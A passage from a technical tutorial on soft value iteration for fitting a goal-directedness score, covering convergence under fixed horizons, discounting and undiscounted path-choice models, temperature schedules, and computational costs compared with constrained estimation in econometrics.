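
For a neural network, the log-likelihood isn't concave in θ, so the search may stop at a local maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower bound on the score for the class. A low result may mean that the policy isn't goal-directed, or only that the search missed a better utility function. Several random starts help to distinguish these cases, and the highest result is still a valid lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues call the bound approximate if the program estimates soft values or expected utilities by simulation, since errors can push the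 result above the true score.

The fitted utility function also needs cautious interpretation, because many reward functions produce the same soft-optimal policy. If the class contains a range of them, θ can keep changing after the score has settled, and two runs can end with the same score but very different utilities.

A reward class can also be too rich. For any policy π that gives every action nonzero probability, log π(a | s) is one of the compatible rewards at β = 1, by the formula of Belomestny and colleagues. If the class contains all such rewards, the best model is the observed policy itself, and the score is T log |A| minus that policy's entropy. The score then measures only how regular the behaviour is. The mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.7 on the right would score 0.225 instead of 0.193, because its bias towards the left would count as part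 of its goal.

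## How many backups are needed with a fixed horizon, a discount or neither?

If the decision problem ends after T decisions, T sweeps give the exact soft values. With a discount factor below 1, the sweeps converge geometrically, and we can calculate in advance how many are enough for a given accuracy. With neither, if the problem ends only when the agent reaches a final state, the sweeps may have no solution to converge to.

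### A fixed horizon

With a fixed horizon of T steps, the backward pass starts from values that are correct by definition and is exact apart from rounding error, so there is no need to check for convergence. It takes T sweeps whether β is 0, 1,000 or negative.

But a fixed horizon also makes the policy depend on the time step. In the earlier problem, "stay" earns 0.2 and returns to the same state, while "leave" earns nothing and ends the run. Without discounting and at β = 1, the probability of staying is 0.550 at the last decision, 0.576 with two decisions left and 0.590 with three. It approaches 0.611 as the number of remaining decisions grows. Using one of these probabilities at every step would give the wrong likelihoods at the others.

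The result is exact because a state that includes the time step can never recur, so there are no cycles. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) proves a matching result for networks that represent the choice of several items from a list of m. The nodes lie in m + 2 tiers and every move leads to a later tier, so m + 2 sweeps give exact values regardless of the starting values.

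### Why a discount makes the sweeps converge

With an infinite horizon, k sweeps from W = 0 solve the problem with k decisions left, so each additional sweep extends the lookahead by one step. A discount makes distant steps matter less, so the sweeps converge.

Kang gives a short proof. Run one sweep from each of two sets of values, W and W′, that differ by at most ε in any state. The rewards are the same in both, and an average over next states can't differ by more than the values it averages, so x differs by at most γε. Each exponential then changes by a factor between e^(−γε) and e^(γε). The same is true of their sum, so its logarithm changes by at most γε. Writing B for one sweep,

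$$\max_s|(BW)(s)-(BW')(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|W(s)-W'(s)|.$$

Such an operation is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and every sweep multiplies the largest distance to it by at most γ. β doesn't appear in the inequality, and the proof also works for negative β.

### From an error in x to an error in a log-probability

The score uses log-probabilities, and log π(a | s) = x(s, a) − W(s). If every x is within ε of its true value, W is too, because a log-sum-exp can't change by more than the largest change in its inputs. Each log-probability is therefore within 2ε of its true value. The error approaches 2ε in the worst case, when x is too high by ε for one unlikely action and too low by ε for all the others.

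Now suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is positive and the program starts from x = 0 everywhere. The true x is largest when every action always earns 1 and all actions tie, which gives (β + γ log |A|)/(1 − γ). After k sweeps, the error in any log-probability is at most

$$2\gamma^k\,\frac{\beta+\gamma\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With four actions, this bound guarantees log-probabilities to within 10⁻⁶ after the following numbers of sweeps.

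| Discount factor γ | β = 1 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 168 | 204 |
| 0.99 | 1,988 | 2,362 |
| 0.999 | 22,275 | 26,023 |

Moving γ ten times closer to 1 takes more than ten times as many sweeps, while a hundredfold increase in β adds about a fifth. β affects only the size of the initial error, and the number of sweeps grows with the logarithm of that error. (The earlier listing starts from W = 0 instead of x = 0, which costs at most one extra sweep.)

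This is true only if the tolerance applies to x. A program that stores the unscaled values Q multiplies their errors by β when it applies the softmax, so at β = 100, an error of 10⁻⁶ in Q can become an error of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in a log-probability. Jhaveri and colleagues also bound the error in the probabilities themselves. In scaled terms, if x is off by less than ½, the probability of any set of actions is off by at most about 0.61 times the error in x.

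### When to stop

The bound assumes the worst possible starting error. A running program can use the change it observes instead. If δ is the largest change in W during the latest sweep, later changes are at most γδ, γ²δ and so on. The values that entered the sweep were therefore within δ/(1 − γ) of the truth. The x values computed from them are within γδ/(1 − γ), and the log-probabilities are within twice that. To guarantee a tolerance τ on the log-probabilities, stop when

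$$\delta\;\le\;\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\tau}{2\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If a program instead stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶, its log-probabilities could be wrong by 2 × 10⁻⁴, because many more small changes in the same direction would have followed.

The errors also add up in the score. Over 1,000 recorded decisions, an error of 10⁻⁶ in each log-probability can change the total by 0.001. With the discounted likelihood, the per-decision error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) instead of the number of decisions.

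### Why the probabilities can settle first

In the later sweeps, much of the change is a rise common to all the values, which the softmax ignores.

In the extreme case, every reward is zero. With two actions in each state, the action probabilities are ½ after the first sweep and never change, while W keeps rising towards (log 2)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this limit is 69.3, and approximating it accurately takes a couple of thousand sweeps.

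The stay-or-leave problem is more typical. With γ = 0.98 and β = 1, the log-probabilities are within 10⁻⁶ of their limits after 24 sweeps, but W needs 860. Only the gap between the values of the two states matters for the choice, and near the solution each sweep shrinks the error in that gap by a factor of about 0.6. (The factor is γ times the probability of staying, since an agent that leaves is in the same absorbing state either way.)

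A stopping rule can take advantage of this. Let M and m be the largest and smallest changes in W over all states during a sweep, with their signs. The remaining error in W is then between m/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ) in every state, measured from the values that entered the sweep. The part common to all states cancels, so every log-probability is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,(M-m)}{1-\gamma}$$

of its true value. This is never looser than the rule based on δ, because M − m is at most 2δ, and it costs one extra minimum per sweep.

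The saving isn't guaranteed. In the earlier two-room problem, an agent chooses a room and stays there for good, so the two rooms' values never mix. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the first choice settles to within 10⁻⁶ after 145 sweeps and the values after 155.

### The gap between soft and hard values

Convergence to the soft values is not convergence to the ordinary optimal ones. For positive β, the unscaled soft value W/β is at least the hard value V*, and each backup adds at most log |A|/β. With discounting, these additions total at most

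$$0\;\le\;\frac{W(s)}{\beta}-V^*(s)\;\le\;\frac{\log|A|}{\beta(1-\gamma)}.$$

With four actions and γ = 0.9, the soft value can exceed the hard value by at most 13.9 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 100. If rewards are at most 1, the hard value can't exceed 10, so entropy can account for more than half of a soft value at β = 1. The gap reaches its limit only when all actions are equally good in every state the agent can reach.

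Mellowmax lowers every value by exactly this limit, so its values lie below the hard ones. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the mellowmax values rise steadily towards the hard values as the temperature falls. A single run of soft value iteration therefore gives both an upper and a lower bound on V*.

For a goal-directedness score, the model is supposed to include the value of later randomness, so the gap between soft and hard values isn't an error and more sweeps should not remove it. The gap does matter when someone uses a large β to approximate the maximum. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound requires β of about 13,900 to get within 0.01 of the hard values, which an ordinary hard pass would compute directly.

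### Lowering the temperature during iteration

Some programs lower the temperature from one sweep to the next so that the soft values converge to the hard ones, because a fixed temperature leaves a permanent gap between them. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, derived how fast the values converge. If each sweep multiplies the temperature by a factor smaller than γ, the distance to the hard values shrinks like γ^k over k sweeps, as it does for hard backups. If the temperature falls more slowly, the distance shrinks only as fast as the temperature.

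They tested this on a grid six cells wide and four high, with γ = 0.9. Each step gives a reward of −1, except in the bottom row, which is a cliff where a step gives −100. The target is in the bottom right corner. In some versions, a random wind pushes the agent one cell off course. The table gives the number of sweeps they report for an accuracy of 10⁻⁸.

| Temperature at sweep k | No wind | Wind on 15% of steps | Wind on 30% of steps |
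|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard backups) | 18 | 24 | 31 |
| 0.45^k | 29 | 27 | 32 |
| 0.9^k | 166 | 55 | 54 |
| 1/k | 15,691 | 136 | 93 |
| 1/√k | 247,394 | 6,379 | 3,440 |

The "accuracy" in this table is almost certainly the change between successive sweeps, not the distance to the hard values. Twenty-one equally short routes lead from the top left corner to the target. The earlier recursion for N, which measures the entropy available among tied optimal actions, gives 2.46 there, so the soft value exceeds the hard one by about 2.46 times the temperature. If the temperature is 1/k, this excess changes by 2.46/k² per sweep, which drops below 10⁻⁸ at k ≈ 15,690. For 1/√k, the change drops below 10⁻⁸ at about 247,390. Both match the reported counts, but after that many sweeps the values are still off by about 0.00016 and 0.005, respectively.

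The loss of ties could also be a simple explanation for the effect of the wind. Wind makes some of the 21 routes better than others, and without exact ties the excess approaches zero much faster than the temperature does. Smirnova and Dohmatob instead conclude that soft backups do comparatively well in random environments.

Fast schedules cause a separate problem for the action probabilities. The values carried back from the next state contain entropy weighted by the previous, higher temperature, but the softmax divides them by the current one. If each sweep multiplies the temperature by ρ, the entropy of later choices has an effective discount factor of γ/ρ instead of γ. Suppose two actions are tied for best, and the first leads to two tied continuations while the second leads to one. At γ = 0.9, the maximum entropy policy favours the first by 2^0.9, or 1.87 to 1. The 0.9^k schedule gives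 2 to 1, and the 0.45^k schedule, which gets the values right soonest, gives 4 to 1.

These slow rates don't contradict Müller and Cayci's exponential rate, which applies to the soft-optimal policy's expected utility without the entropy bonus. Where actions tie, the gap between the soft and hard values still shrinks only in proportion to 1/β.

None of this helps fit a finite β. The model at a given β is the fixed point at that β, so the temperature should change only between runs of soft value iteration. For infinite β, the exact two-pass method needs no schedule.

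### No horizon and no discount

Many tasks have no fixed length and end when the agent reaches a goal. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) describes the standard example from transport research. A traveller chooses one road after another until reaching the destination, an absorbing state, and nothing is discounted. The usual model, recursive logit, applies the soft backup to this problem, with the economists' random shocks as the source of mistakes.

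In a deterministic shortest-path problem, an optimal path need not visit any state twice, so hard backups finish within as many sweeps as there are states. This requires that no cycle has positive total reward, since an optimal agent would repeat such a cycle forever. The bound doesn't apply to soft backups, because they give some probability to every path, including those that repeat a cycle any number of times.

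The smallest example has one state with three actions. Two of them cost c and return to the same state. The third exits with reward 0. The recursion gives

$$W=\log\big(2e^{-\beta c+W}+1\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^W=\frac{1}{1-2e^{-\beta c}}.$$

This is finite and positive only if 2e^(−βc) < 1, that is, βc > log 2 ≈ 0.693. When a solution exists, the exit probability is 1 − 2e^(−βc), which is 0.264 at c = β = 1.

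The condition follows from counting routes. There are 2ⁿ ways to loop n times before leaving, each with weight e^(−βcn), so each extra loop multiplies the combined weight by 2e^(−βc). If this factor is at least 1, the sum over all n is infinite. A perfect agent would still leave at once for any positive c.

Adding a reward for exiting wouldn't help. Every route that ends includes this reward, so it multiplies all their weights by the same factor and changes neither the condition nor the exit probability.

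The next table includes a second version of the model, in which the run continues in an absorbing state with three unrewarded actions after the exit, as suggested earlier for runs of different lengths. The sweep counts are for the first version, starting from W = 0.

| βc | Exit probability, run stops at exit | Average loops before exit | Sweeps for W to be within 10⁻⁶ | Exit probability, decisions continue after exit |
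|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no solution | – | – | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | no solution | – | – | 0.596 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 145 | 2,016 | 0.669 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 2.8 | 45 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.37 | 10 | 0.910 |

At βc = 1, the model in the first version exits less often than an agent choosing at random, which exits a third of the time. Looping is penalized, but each loop also brings another choice and therefore more entropy. In the second version, which is equivalent to mellowmax, looping has no such advantage. The exit probability is 1 − ⅔e^(−βc), which correctly gives ⅓ at β = 0.

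The usual stopping test can miss this failure. When βc = log 2, W after k sweeps is log(k + 1), which grows without bound but ever more slowly. A program that stops when W changes by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop after about a million sweeps and report W ≈ 13.8. The discounted error bounds don't apply here because they divide by 1 − γ.

### Policies that surely terminate

For the general case, it is useful to consider proper policies. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as proper if its expected number of steps before termination has a finite bound that holds for every starting state. The paper sketches a proof that, under conditions from the theory of shortest paths with random transitions, an optimal proper policy exists, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, and soft value iteration converges to that solution.

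The classical theory broadly requires that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has a value of minus infinity from some state. In the looping example, the improper policy to check picks one of the two loops uniformly at random forever. Each decision contributes −βc in scaled reward and log 2 in entropy, so the total falls to minus infinity exactly when βc > log 2, the same condition we found by solving the equation.

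Like Neu and colleagues, van Niekerk and colleagues penalise divergence from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. With a uniform reference, the two objectives differ by a constant at every step, which affects the policy if the agent controls the number of steps. In the looping example, this constant accounts for the whole difference between exit probabilities of 0.264 and 0.755.

For deterministic transitions, the exponentiated values e^W satisfy a set of linear equations, so it is easier to check whether a solution exists. A solution is guaranteed if, in every state, the sum of exp(βr) over the actions that don't end the run is less than 1. Mai and Frejinger (2022), in *Undiscounted recursive path choice models*, prove that the recursive logit backup is a contraction under certain assumptions on the parameter values. They also show that the backup is not a contraction for nested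 recursive logit, an extension that lets the scale of the random shocks vary between places. On two real data sets, their least-squares method for the nested model outperformed two forms of value iteration. MEG uses a single β everywhere, so the result for the plain model is the relevant one.

Cycles can rule out a solution altogether. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, consider a junction with two side streets. From either street the traveller can return to the junction or go on to the destination. If g₁ and g₂ are the total rewards of the two round trips, a finite solution exists only when

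$$e^{\beta g_1}+e^{\beta g_2}<1.$$

For positive β, both round trips must therefore have negative total reward, and their weights must sum to less than 1. If their total rewards are equal and opposite, the weights sum to at least 2, so no β gives a solution.

Continuing the decisions after arrival again helps, but only within limits. Each round trip involves two choices between two options, so its weight falls by a factor of 4. With round trips worth g and −g, solutions then exist when |βg| is below about 1.32. Above that, the reward from repeating the positive-reward loop is too large for a solution to exist.

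### What this means for a search over β

Gradient ascent and Newton's method both call soft value iteration at every trial value of β, and any of those calls can fail without a horizon or a discount. Tran, Mai and Ha describe this as a practical problem in path-choice research. When value iteration diverges partway through the parameter search, the likelihood becomes invalid, so researchers have to choose the starting parameters carefully. In the looping example, if the run stops at the exit, the values that fail include β = 0, the natural starting point in the earlier sections.

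The fitted β can also be misleading there. With c = 1, an agent that chooses uniformly exits a third of the time, and the model matches it at β = log 3 ≈ 1.10, not at 0. If decisions continue after the exit, the best β is 0, as MEG requires.

So for MEG the decisions should continue after the exit. Then β = 0 always has a solution if uniform choice is certain to end the run. The values of β that have a solution form an interval, because the scaled value of the start is a convex function of β. In both examples, the model's expected utility becomes unbounded at the ends of this interval, so the β that matches an agent with finite expected utility lies inside it. If the backups fail to converge at a trial β, the search should move back towards the last value that worked, for example by halving the step. It shouldn't compute a likelihood from the unconverged values.

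Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid the failures:

- Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, limits the number of choices a traveller can make. This is in effect a finite horizon. It is especially useful when some roads have features that travellers like, because these can make a round trip attractive.
- Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, limit the accumulated cost, such as travel time or battery charge, and add the cost so far to the state. If every move has a positive cost in whole units, no extended state can recur, and they prove that the solution is unique. They report stable estimates in highly cyclic networks, where the standard method typically fails.
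- Tran, Mai and Ha make the values variables in the optimisation, alongside the parameters. They replace the equality in the soft Bellman equation with "at least", which makes the problem convex, and show that the best solution satisfies the equality anyway if every state is reachable from the observed starting points. A solver then never has to run value iteration at parameters for which it diverges.

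The first two methods change the model by giving zero probability to routes beyond the limit. An observed route that exceeds the limit has a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so the limit must be at least as long as the longest observed route. The third method keeps the model but fails when no solution exists, as in the network whose round trips gain and lose the same amount. For a known utility function, it would maximise βu − E[W₀] jointly over β and W, where u is the observed expected utility. The constraints remain convex even with random transitions, because x is linear in β and W.

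### Choosing between the three settings

Each setting describes a different agent, and the description should decide the choice before the number of sweeps does.

| Setting | What it assumes about the agent | Policy | Sweeps | Does a solution exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | It knows how many decisions are left and cares equally about all of them | Changes with time | Exactly T | Always |
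| Discount | It gives each later step less weight, or faces a constant risk that the run ends | The same at every step | Grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ) | Always |
| Neither, until exit | It cares equally about every step and influences when the run ends | The same at every step | Depends on β and the rewards | Only for some β, or none |

A fixed horizon fits MEG best because MacDermott and colleagues define the score over a fixed number of decisions. It is the right choice for a game of 50 moves or an experiment that stops after an hour, if the agent could know when it would end. If the recording stops at an arbitrary moment, using its length as the horizon means wrongly assuming that the agent was preparing for the end. One remedy is to run the backward pass over a longer horizon and score only the recorded steps.

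A discount suits an agent whose task has no fixed end. Lowering γ makes the iteration finish sooner, but it also changes the hypothesis about the agent. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.99 and only 0.5% at γ = 0.9. Under γ = 0.9, an agent's steady progress toward a distant goal would therefore look almost random until the goal was near. Raising β doesn't fix this, because a β large enough to explain the early steps implies near-perfect choices in the late ones.

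The third setting is natural when the task ends at a goal and we also want to predict how quickly the agent gets there. Even then, a fixed horizon longer than any plausible run, with an absorbing state after the goal, is usually safer. The fixed-horizon version has a solution at every β. When the undiscounted mellowmax version also has one, the early decisions of the fixed-horizon policy approach it as the horizon grows.

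## What does the whole computation cost, and how can it be reduced?

Most of the computation in a sweep goes into finding the expected next value, the sum of P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) over next states, for every state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, this takes |S|²|A| multiplications if the program stores a full table of transition probabilities. Usually an action can lead to only a few states. If the program lists only those, at most b for each state and action, it needs at most |S||A|b multiplications. Either way, the log-sum-exp adds |S||A| exponentials and |S| logarithms.

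The table compares a 4 by 10 grid with a problem of 10,000 states. Both have four actions and at most two successors per action, as when a move can fail and leave the agent in place. Each number takes 8 bytes and each state index 4.

| | 4 by 10 grid | 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications per sweep, full table | 6,400 | 400 million |
| Multiplications per sweep, successors only | 320 | 80,000 |
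| Exponentials per sweep | 160 | 40,000 |
| Memory for transitions, full table | 51 kB | 3.2 GB |
| Memory for transitions, successors only | 4 kB | 1 MB |
| Memory for a stationary policy | 1.3 kB | 320 kB |
| Memory for a policy over 100 time steps | 128 kB | 32 MB |

The total work is the work per sweep, times the number of sweeps, times the number of β values the search tries. For 10,000 states, a horizon of 100 and ten values of β, that makes 400 billion multiplications with the full table and 80 million with successors only. At a billion multiplications per second, the first takes about seven minutes and the second less than a tenth of a second. With successors only, the 40 million exponentials take longer than the multiplications, since an exponential usually takes several times as long. On the small grid, even the full table needs only 6.4 million multiplications, so no optimisation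 is needed.

A Newton step in β roughly triples the multiplications because the backward pass then computes the model's expected utility and the curvature as well as W. The forward pass that finds the observed policy's visit frequencies runs only once and takes about as much computation as a backward pass without the exponentials.

### Memory

A time-dependent policy needs T|S||A| numbers, but the score doesn't require storing it. The telescoping identity uses only W at the start, so the backward pass can overwrite old values and keep two arrays of length |S|. The direct method seems to need the whole policy, because the backward pass produces the last step first and the forward pass uses the first step first. Accumulating the log-likelihood backwards avoids the problem:

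$$\ell_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\Big[\log\pi_{\beta,t}(a\mid s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\ell_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here ℓ is 0 after the last decision, and its average over start states is the expected log-likelihood. Computing ℓ takes one more expected value per action in each sweep, but no extra storage that grows with T.

### Fewer transitions and fewer states

Listing successors gives exactly the same answer as the full table. It saves nothing if every action can lead to almost any state, and on small problems the indexing can add more work than it saves.

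Removing states that the agent can't reach from any start state is also exact. Tran and colleagues remove more states with an approximate method for road networks. They solve the model once at a reference set of parameters, compute the expected number of visits to each state, and delete every state below a threshold. On the road network of Borlänge in Sweden, they chose a threshold that removed about 90% of the links. Any route through a deleted state then gets probability zero. This is risky for a goal-directedness score, because an observed policy that performs badly may spend its time in those states.

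### Warm starts

With an infinite horizon, the starting values affect only the number of sweeps, so when the search moves to a new β, it can start from the W it found at the previous one. A better starting point is W + Δ·V, where Δ is the change in β and V is the previous model's expected utility from each state. This is better because V is the derivative of W with respect to β.

In the earlier stay-or-leave problem (γ = 0.98), getting W to within 10⁻⁶ at β = 1 takes 860 sweeps when starting from zero. Starting from the solution at β = 0.9 takes 20 sweeps, and adding the derivative reduces that to 13. Most of this saving comes from the part of W common to both states, which doesn't affect the policy. If the program instead stops when the log-probabilities are accurate, the three starts take 24, 20 and 13 sweeps. A warm start therefore saves fewer sweeps when the program already uses this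 better stopping rule.

Zimmermann and Frejinger report that several route-choice studies combine warm starts with "dynamic accuracy", which means solving for the values precisely only near the best parameters. This suits a search over β because, far from the peak, the search needs only the sign of the gradient. A rough solution gives the correct sign as long as the error it causes in the gradient is smaller than the gradient itself.

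Neither trick helps with a fixed horizon, which always takes T sweeps.

### A linear equation for deterministic problems

If transitions are deterministic and there is no discount, then x(s, a) = βr(s, a) + W(s′). Writing z for e^W turns the soft backup into

$$z(s)=\sum_a e^{\beta r(s,a)}\,z(s'),$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, and z is 1 at the end of a run. Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, derive this equation by treating z as a partition function, the physicist's name for a sum of weights over all configurations. Here the configurations are the runs that start in s.

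The equation is linear in z, so with a fixed horizon the program computes each e^{βr} once per β and then only multiplies and adds in each sweep. With no horizon, linearity lets one linear solve replace the sweeps. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that the 2008 taxi model approximated its values by iteration, while later route-choice models solved the linear system exactly. Differentiating the system with respect to β gives a second system with the same matrix, so the gradient takes little extra computation.

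A linear solver can return an answer when the model has none. In the earlier example with two loops of cost c and an exit, the equation is z = 2e^(−βc)z + 1. At βc = 1 the solution is 3.78, which gives the correct exit probability of 0.264. At βc = 0.5 the solver returns −4.69, which isn't the exponential of any W. The program should therefore check that z is positive everywhere, which is sufficient if every state can reach the end of the run.

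For MEG, where decisions continue after the exit, the right-hand side needs a factor of 1/|A|, as in mellowmax. The solution at βc = 0.5 is then 0.560, and the exit probability is 0.596, as before. Rahme and Adams add a more general penalty μ to the exponent at every step, and show that a solution exists if μ < −log |A| and no reward is positive. Mellowmax has μ = −log |A|, so this result doesn't cover it, but a solution still exists for such rewards and positive β if choosing actions uniformly at random is certain to end the run.

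Discounting makes the equation nonlinear because it replaces z(s′) with z(s′)^γ. Random transitions also make it nonlinear because the exponential of an average of W is a product of powers of z. Averaging z instead would restore a linear equation, but that is the path-based model. Rahme and Adams reject it because its "policy" depends on the next state, which the agent can't know when it acts.

### Soft policy iteration

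A linear solve can also speed up discounted problems with random transitions. Soft policy iteration starts with any policy π and computes its scaled value with entropy included:

$$W_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\beta r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_\pi(s')\Big].$$

The policy is fixed, so this equation is linear in W_π. Neu and colleagues give the corresponding equation for average reward. The algorithm then computes x from W_π, takes the softmax as the new policy, and repeats.

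This is Newton's method applied to the soft Bellman equation. (The earlier Newton's method searched for β, while this one searches for W at a fixed β.) Newton's method replaces the backup B by its tangent at the current W. The derivatives of a log-sum-exp are the softmax probabilities, so the slope of the tangent is γP_π, where P_π holds the state-to-state transition probabilities under the softmax policy. The Newton step is

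$$W_{\text{new}}=W-(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(W-BW).$$

By the one-state result, BW is the sum of the softmax policy's expected scaled reward, its entropy, and γP_πW. Substituting this and rearranging gives the equation for W_π above, so W_new is the softmax policy's value.

In the stay-or-leave problem, starting from W = 0, the errors after the first, second and third steps are 0.015, 0.00006 and about 10⁻⁹. Convergence doesn't depend on a good start, because after the first step the values never exceed the solution, and each later step gets at least as close to it as a sweep would.

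The drawback is that each step involves solving a system of equations, which in general takes about |S|³/3 multiplications, or 21,000 for the small grid and 330 billion for 10,000 states. Grids need far fewer, because the agent moves only to neighbouring squares. If the program numbers the squares along the short side, the matrix's nonzero entries all lie close to the diagonal, and a solver that exploits this needs about 1,000 multiplications for the 4 by 10 grid and 100 million for a 100 by 100 grid. The next table compares five such steps on the larger grid with the numbers of sweeps shown earlier to guarantee an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ at β = 1.

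| Discount factor | Sweeps | Multiplications, sweeps | Multiplications, five Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 168 | 13 million | 500 million |
| 0.99 | 1,988 | 160 million | 500 million |
| 0.999 | 22,275 | 1.8 billion | 500 million |

Sweeps take less computation than linear solves until γ gets very close to 1, and they keep this advantage at even higher γ if the probabilities converge before the values do. Ordering the states better reduces the computation needed for the linear solves. Solving with the same matrix for one more right-hand side also gives the model's expected utility, and hence the gradient in β.

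### Nested fixed points in econometrics

Economists have studied the same cost problem since 1987, when John Rust published the nested fixed-point algorithm. Its outer loop searches for the parameters that maximise a likelihood, and its inner loop solves a log-sum-exp Bellman equation at each trial value. Algorithm 1 has the same structure, with β as the only parameter.

*Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, a software page, describes Rust's example of replacing bus engines at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company. Each month the maintenance manager decides whether to replace a bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the unknown parameters include the cost of a new engine.

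In *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, Su and Judd (2012) proposed removing the inner loop by treating the value of every state as an extra variable and imposing the Bellman equation as a constraint. A general-purpose solver handles the whole problem, so the values have to satisfy the equation only at the end of the search. On simulated bus data, this method was hundreds of times faster than the nested one.

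But the nested method in that comparison used only ordinary sweeps in its inner loop. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), in a comment on the paper, reran the experiment with Rust's original design, which makes a few sweeps and then switches to Newton steps. The table combines their results with Su and Judd's, which Iskhakov and colleagues reproduce in their slides. The two studies used different computers, so times are comparable only within each study.

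| Study and method | Discount factor | Seconds | Sweeps | Newton steps | Converged, of 1,250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Judd, nested | 0.975 | 24.60 | 134,748 | – | 998 |
| Su and Judd, nested | 0.995 | 111.60 | 748,487 | – | 950 |
| Su and Judd, constrained | 0.975 | 0.13 | – | – | 1,240 |
| Su and Judd, constrained | 0.995 | 0.14 | – | – | 965 |
| Iskhakov and colleagues, nested | 0.975 | 0.068 | 156 | 51 | 1,250 |
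| Iskhakov and colleagues, nested | 0.995 | 0.069 | 146 | 55 | 1,250 |
| Iskhakov and colleagues, constrained | 0.975 | 0.054 | – | – | 1,246 |
| Iskhakov and colleagues, constrained | 0.995 | 0.080 | – | – | 1,206 |

The advantage over the nested method disappears once the nested method's inner loop is efficient, and the nested method's running time then no longer depends on the discount factor. In one demonstration at γ = 0.9999, the values were still changing by 0.08 per sweep after 10,000 sweeps, while two sweeps and four Newton steps reduced the change to about 4 × 10⁻¹².

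Rust's rule for when to switch to Newton steps is useful for soft value iteration generally. If each sweep's change is almost exactly γ times the previous one, the remaining error is nearly the same in every state, and one Newton step removes such an error.

Sample size makes a larger difference. The nested method computes the action probabilities without using the data, then looks up those of the observed actions. The constrained solver has to process the data repeatedly while it adjusts the values. In a 2016 comment in *Econometrica*, Iskhakov and colleagues fitted lines to their timings. At a million observations, these lines give about 1.2 seconds for the nested method and 16 for the constrained one. They add that the constrained method may be infeasible with a finite horizon, because every state then needs a separate variable for each time step.

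### Constrained estimation without a discount

The case for constraints is stronger in undiscounted problems, where the inner loop can fail. Tran and colleagues solve the convex problem described earlier by rewriting each log-sum-exp constraint in terms of exponential cones, a standard form that the commercial solver MOSEK accepts.

On networks without cycles, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates, and the constrained one was faster. It took 28 seconds against the nested method's 333 on 34,291 purchases from a jewellery shop, and 7 seconds against 71 on 16,989 book purchases. The choice of baseline may explain part of this gap, as it did for the buses, because the nested method in these tests used matrix-based value iteration, while a network without cycles needs only one backward pass in the right order.

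Cyclic networks are a better test of whether constraints are worth using. Tran and colleagues ran both methods 40 times on each of 20 synthetic networks. The nested method's success rate ranged from 2.5% to 85% across the networks. The constrained method succeeded in every run on 15 of them. On one 50-node network, however, it succeeded in only 47.5% of runs, compared with 85% for the nested method, and took about 400 seconds per successful run, compared with 11.

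On the trimmed Borlänge network, the nested method took 46 seconds and the constrained method took 363, but the nested result was useless because its log-likelihood was positive. Tran and colleagues had deliberately left out the usual safeguards, such as replacing invalid values. On the full network of 7,459 links, the nested method failed from its standard starting point but converged when it started from the constrained method's estimates for the trimmed network.

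The constrained method isn't worthwhile for a known utility function with a fixed horizon or a discount, because there is only one parameter and the inner loop always has a solution. It becomes more attractive when the utility function has many unknown weights. On networks without cycles, its running time barely grew with the number of parameters, while the nested method's grew roughly in proportion. That comparison doesn't apply to neural networks, because the problem is no longer convex.

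### When there are too many states to list

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, which is easy to handle, but thirty give about a billion. At that size, W alone takes 8.6 GB, and the transition lists take about 100 GB with four actions and two successors each, unless the program computes successors from a rule instead of storing them. With forty variables, W alone would need nearly 9 TB. Exact computation on one machine therefore becomes impractical at around a billion states, and much sooner with a full transition table, which takes 320 GB at 100,000 states.

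Estimation requires repeated solves, so its running time can limit model size more than a single solve does. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a bicycle model with 42,384 links that took an hour to estimate, and a model of travel by several modes with 127,873 links that took 96 hours. Allowing for correlation between overlapping routes raised the bicycle model's time to 336 hours. They warn that such times depend heavily on the data, the code and the hardware.

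Beyond that size, the usual approach is to sample transitions and represent the values with a function that has fewer parameters than there are states. Kang shows that a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the soft backup of x. The squared error is biased, however, because it also includes the variance of the sampled values. Minimising it therefore favours values that vary little between possible next states, even if they are wrong. Two independent samples of the next state from the same state and action would fix this, but recordings rarely contain them.

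Noise in x also biases W upwards, because the log-sum-exp is convex. In the two-step example where "go" reaches A half the time, the correct W at the start is 1.553. Estimating it from one sampled next state for "go" gives 1.744 or 1.386, which average 1.565. These errors can accumulate over many steps.

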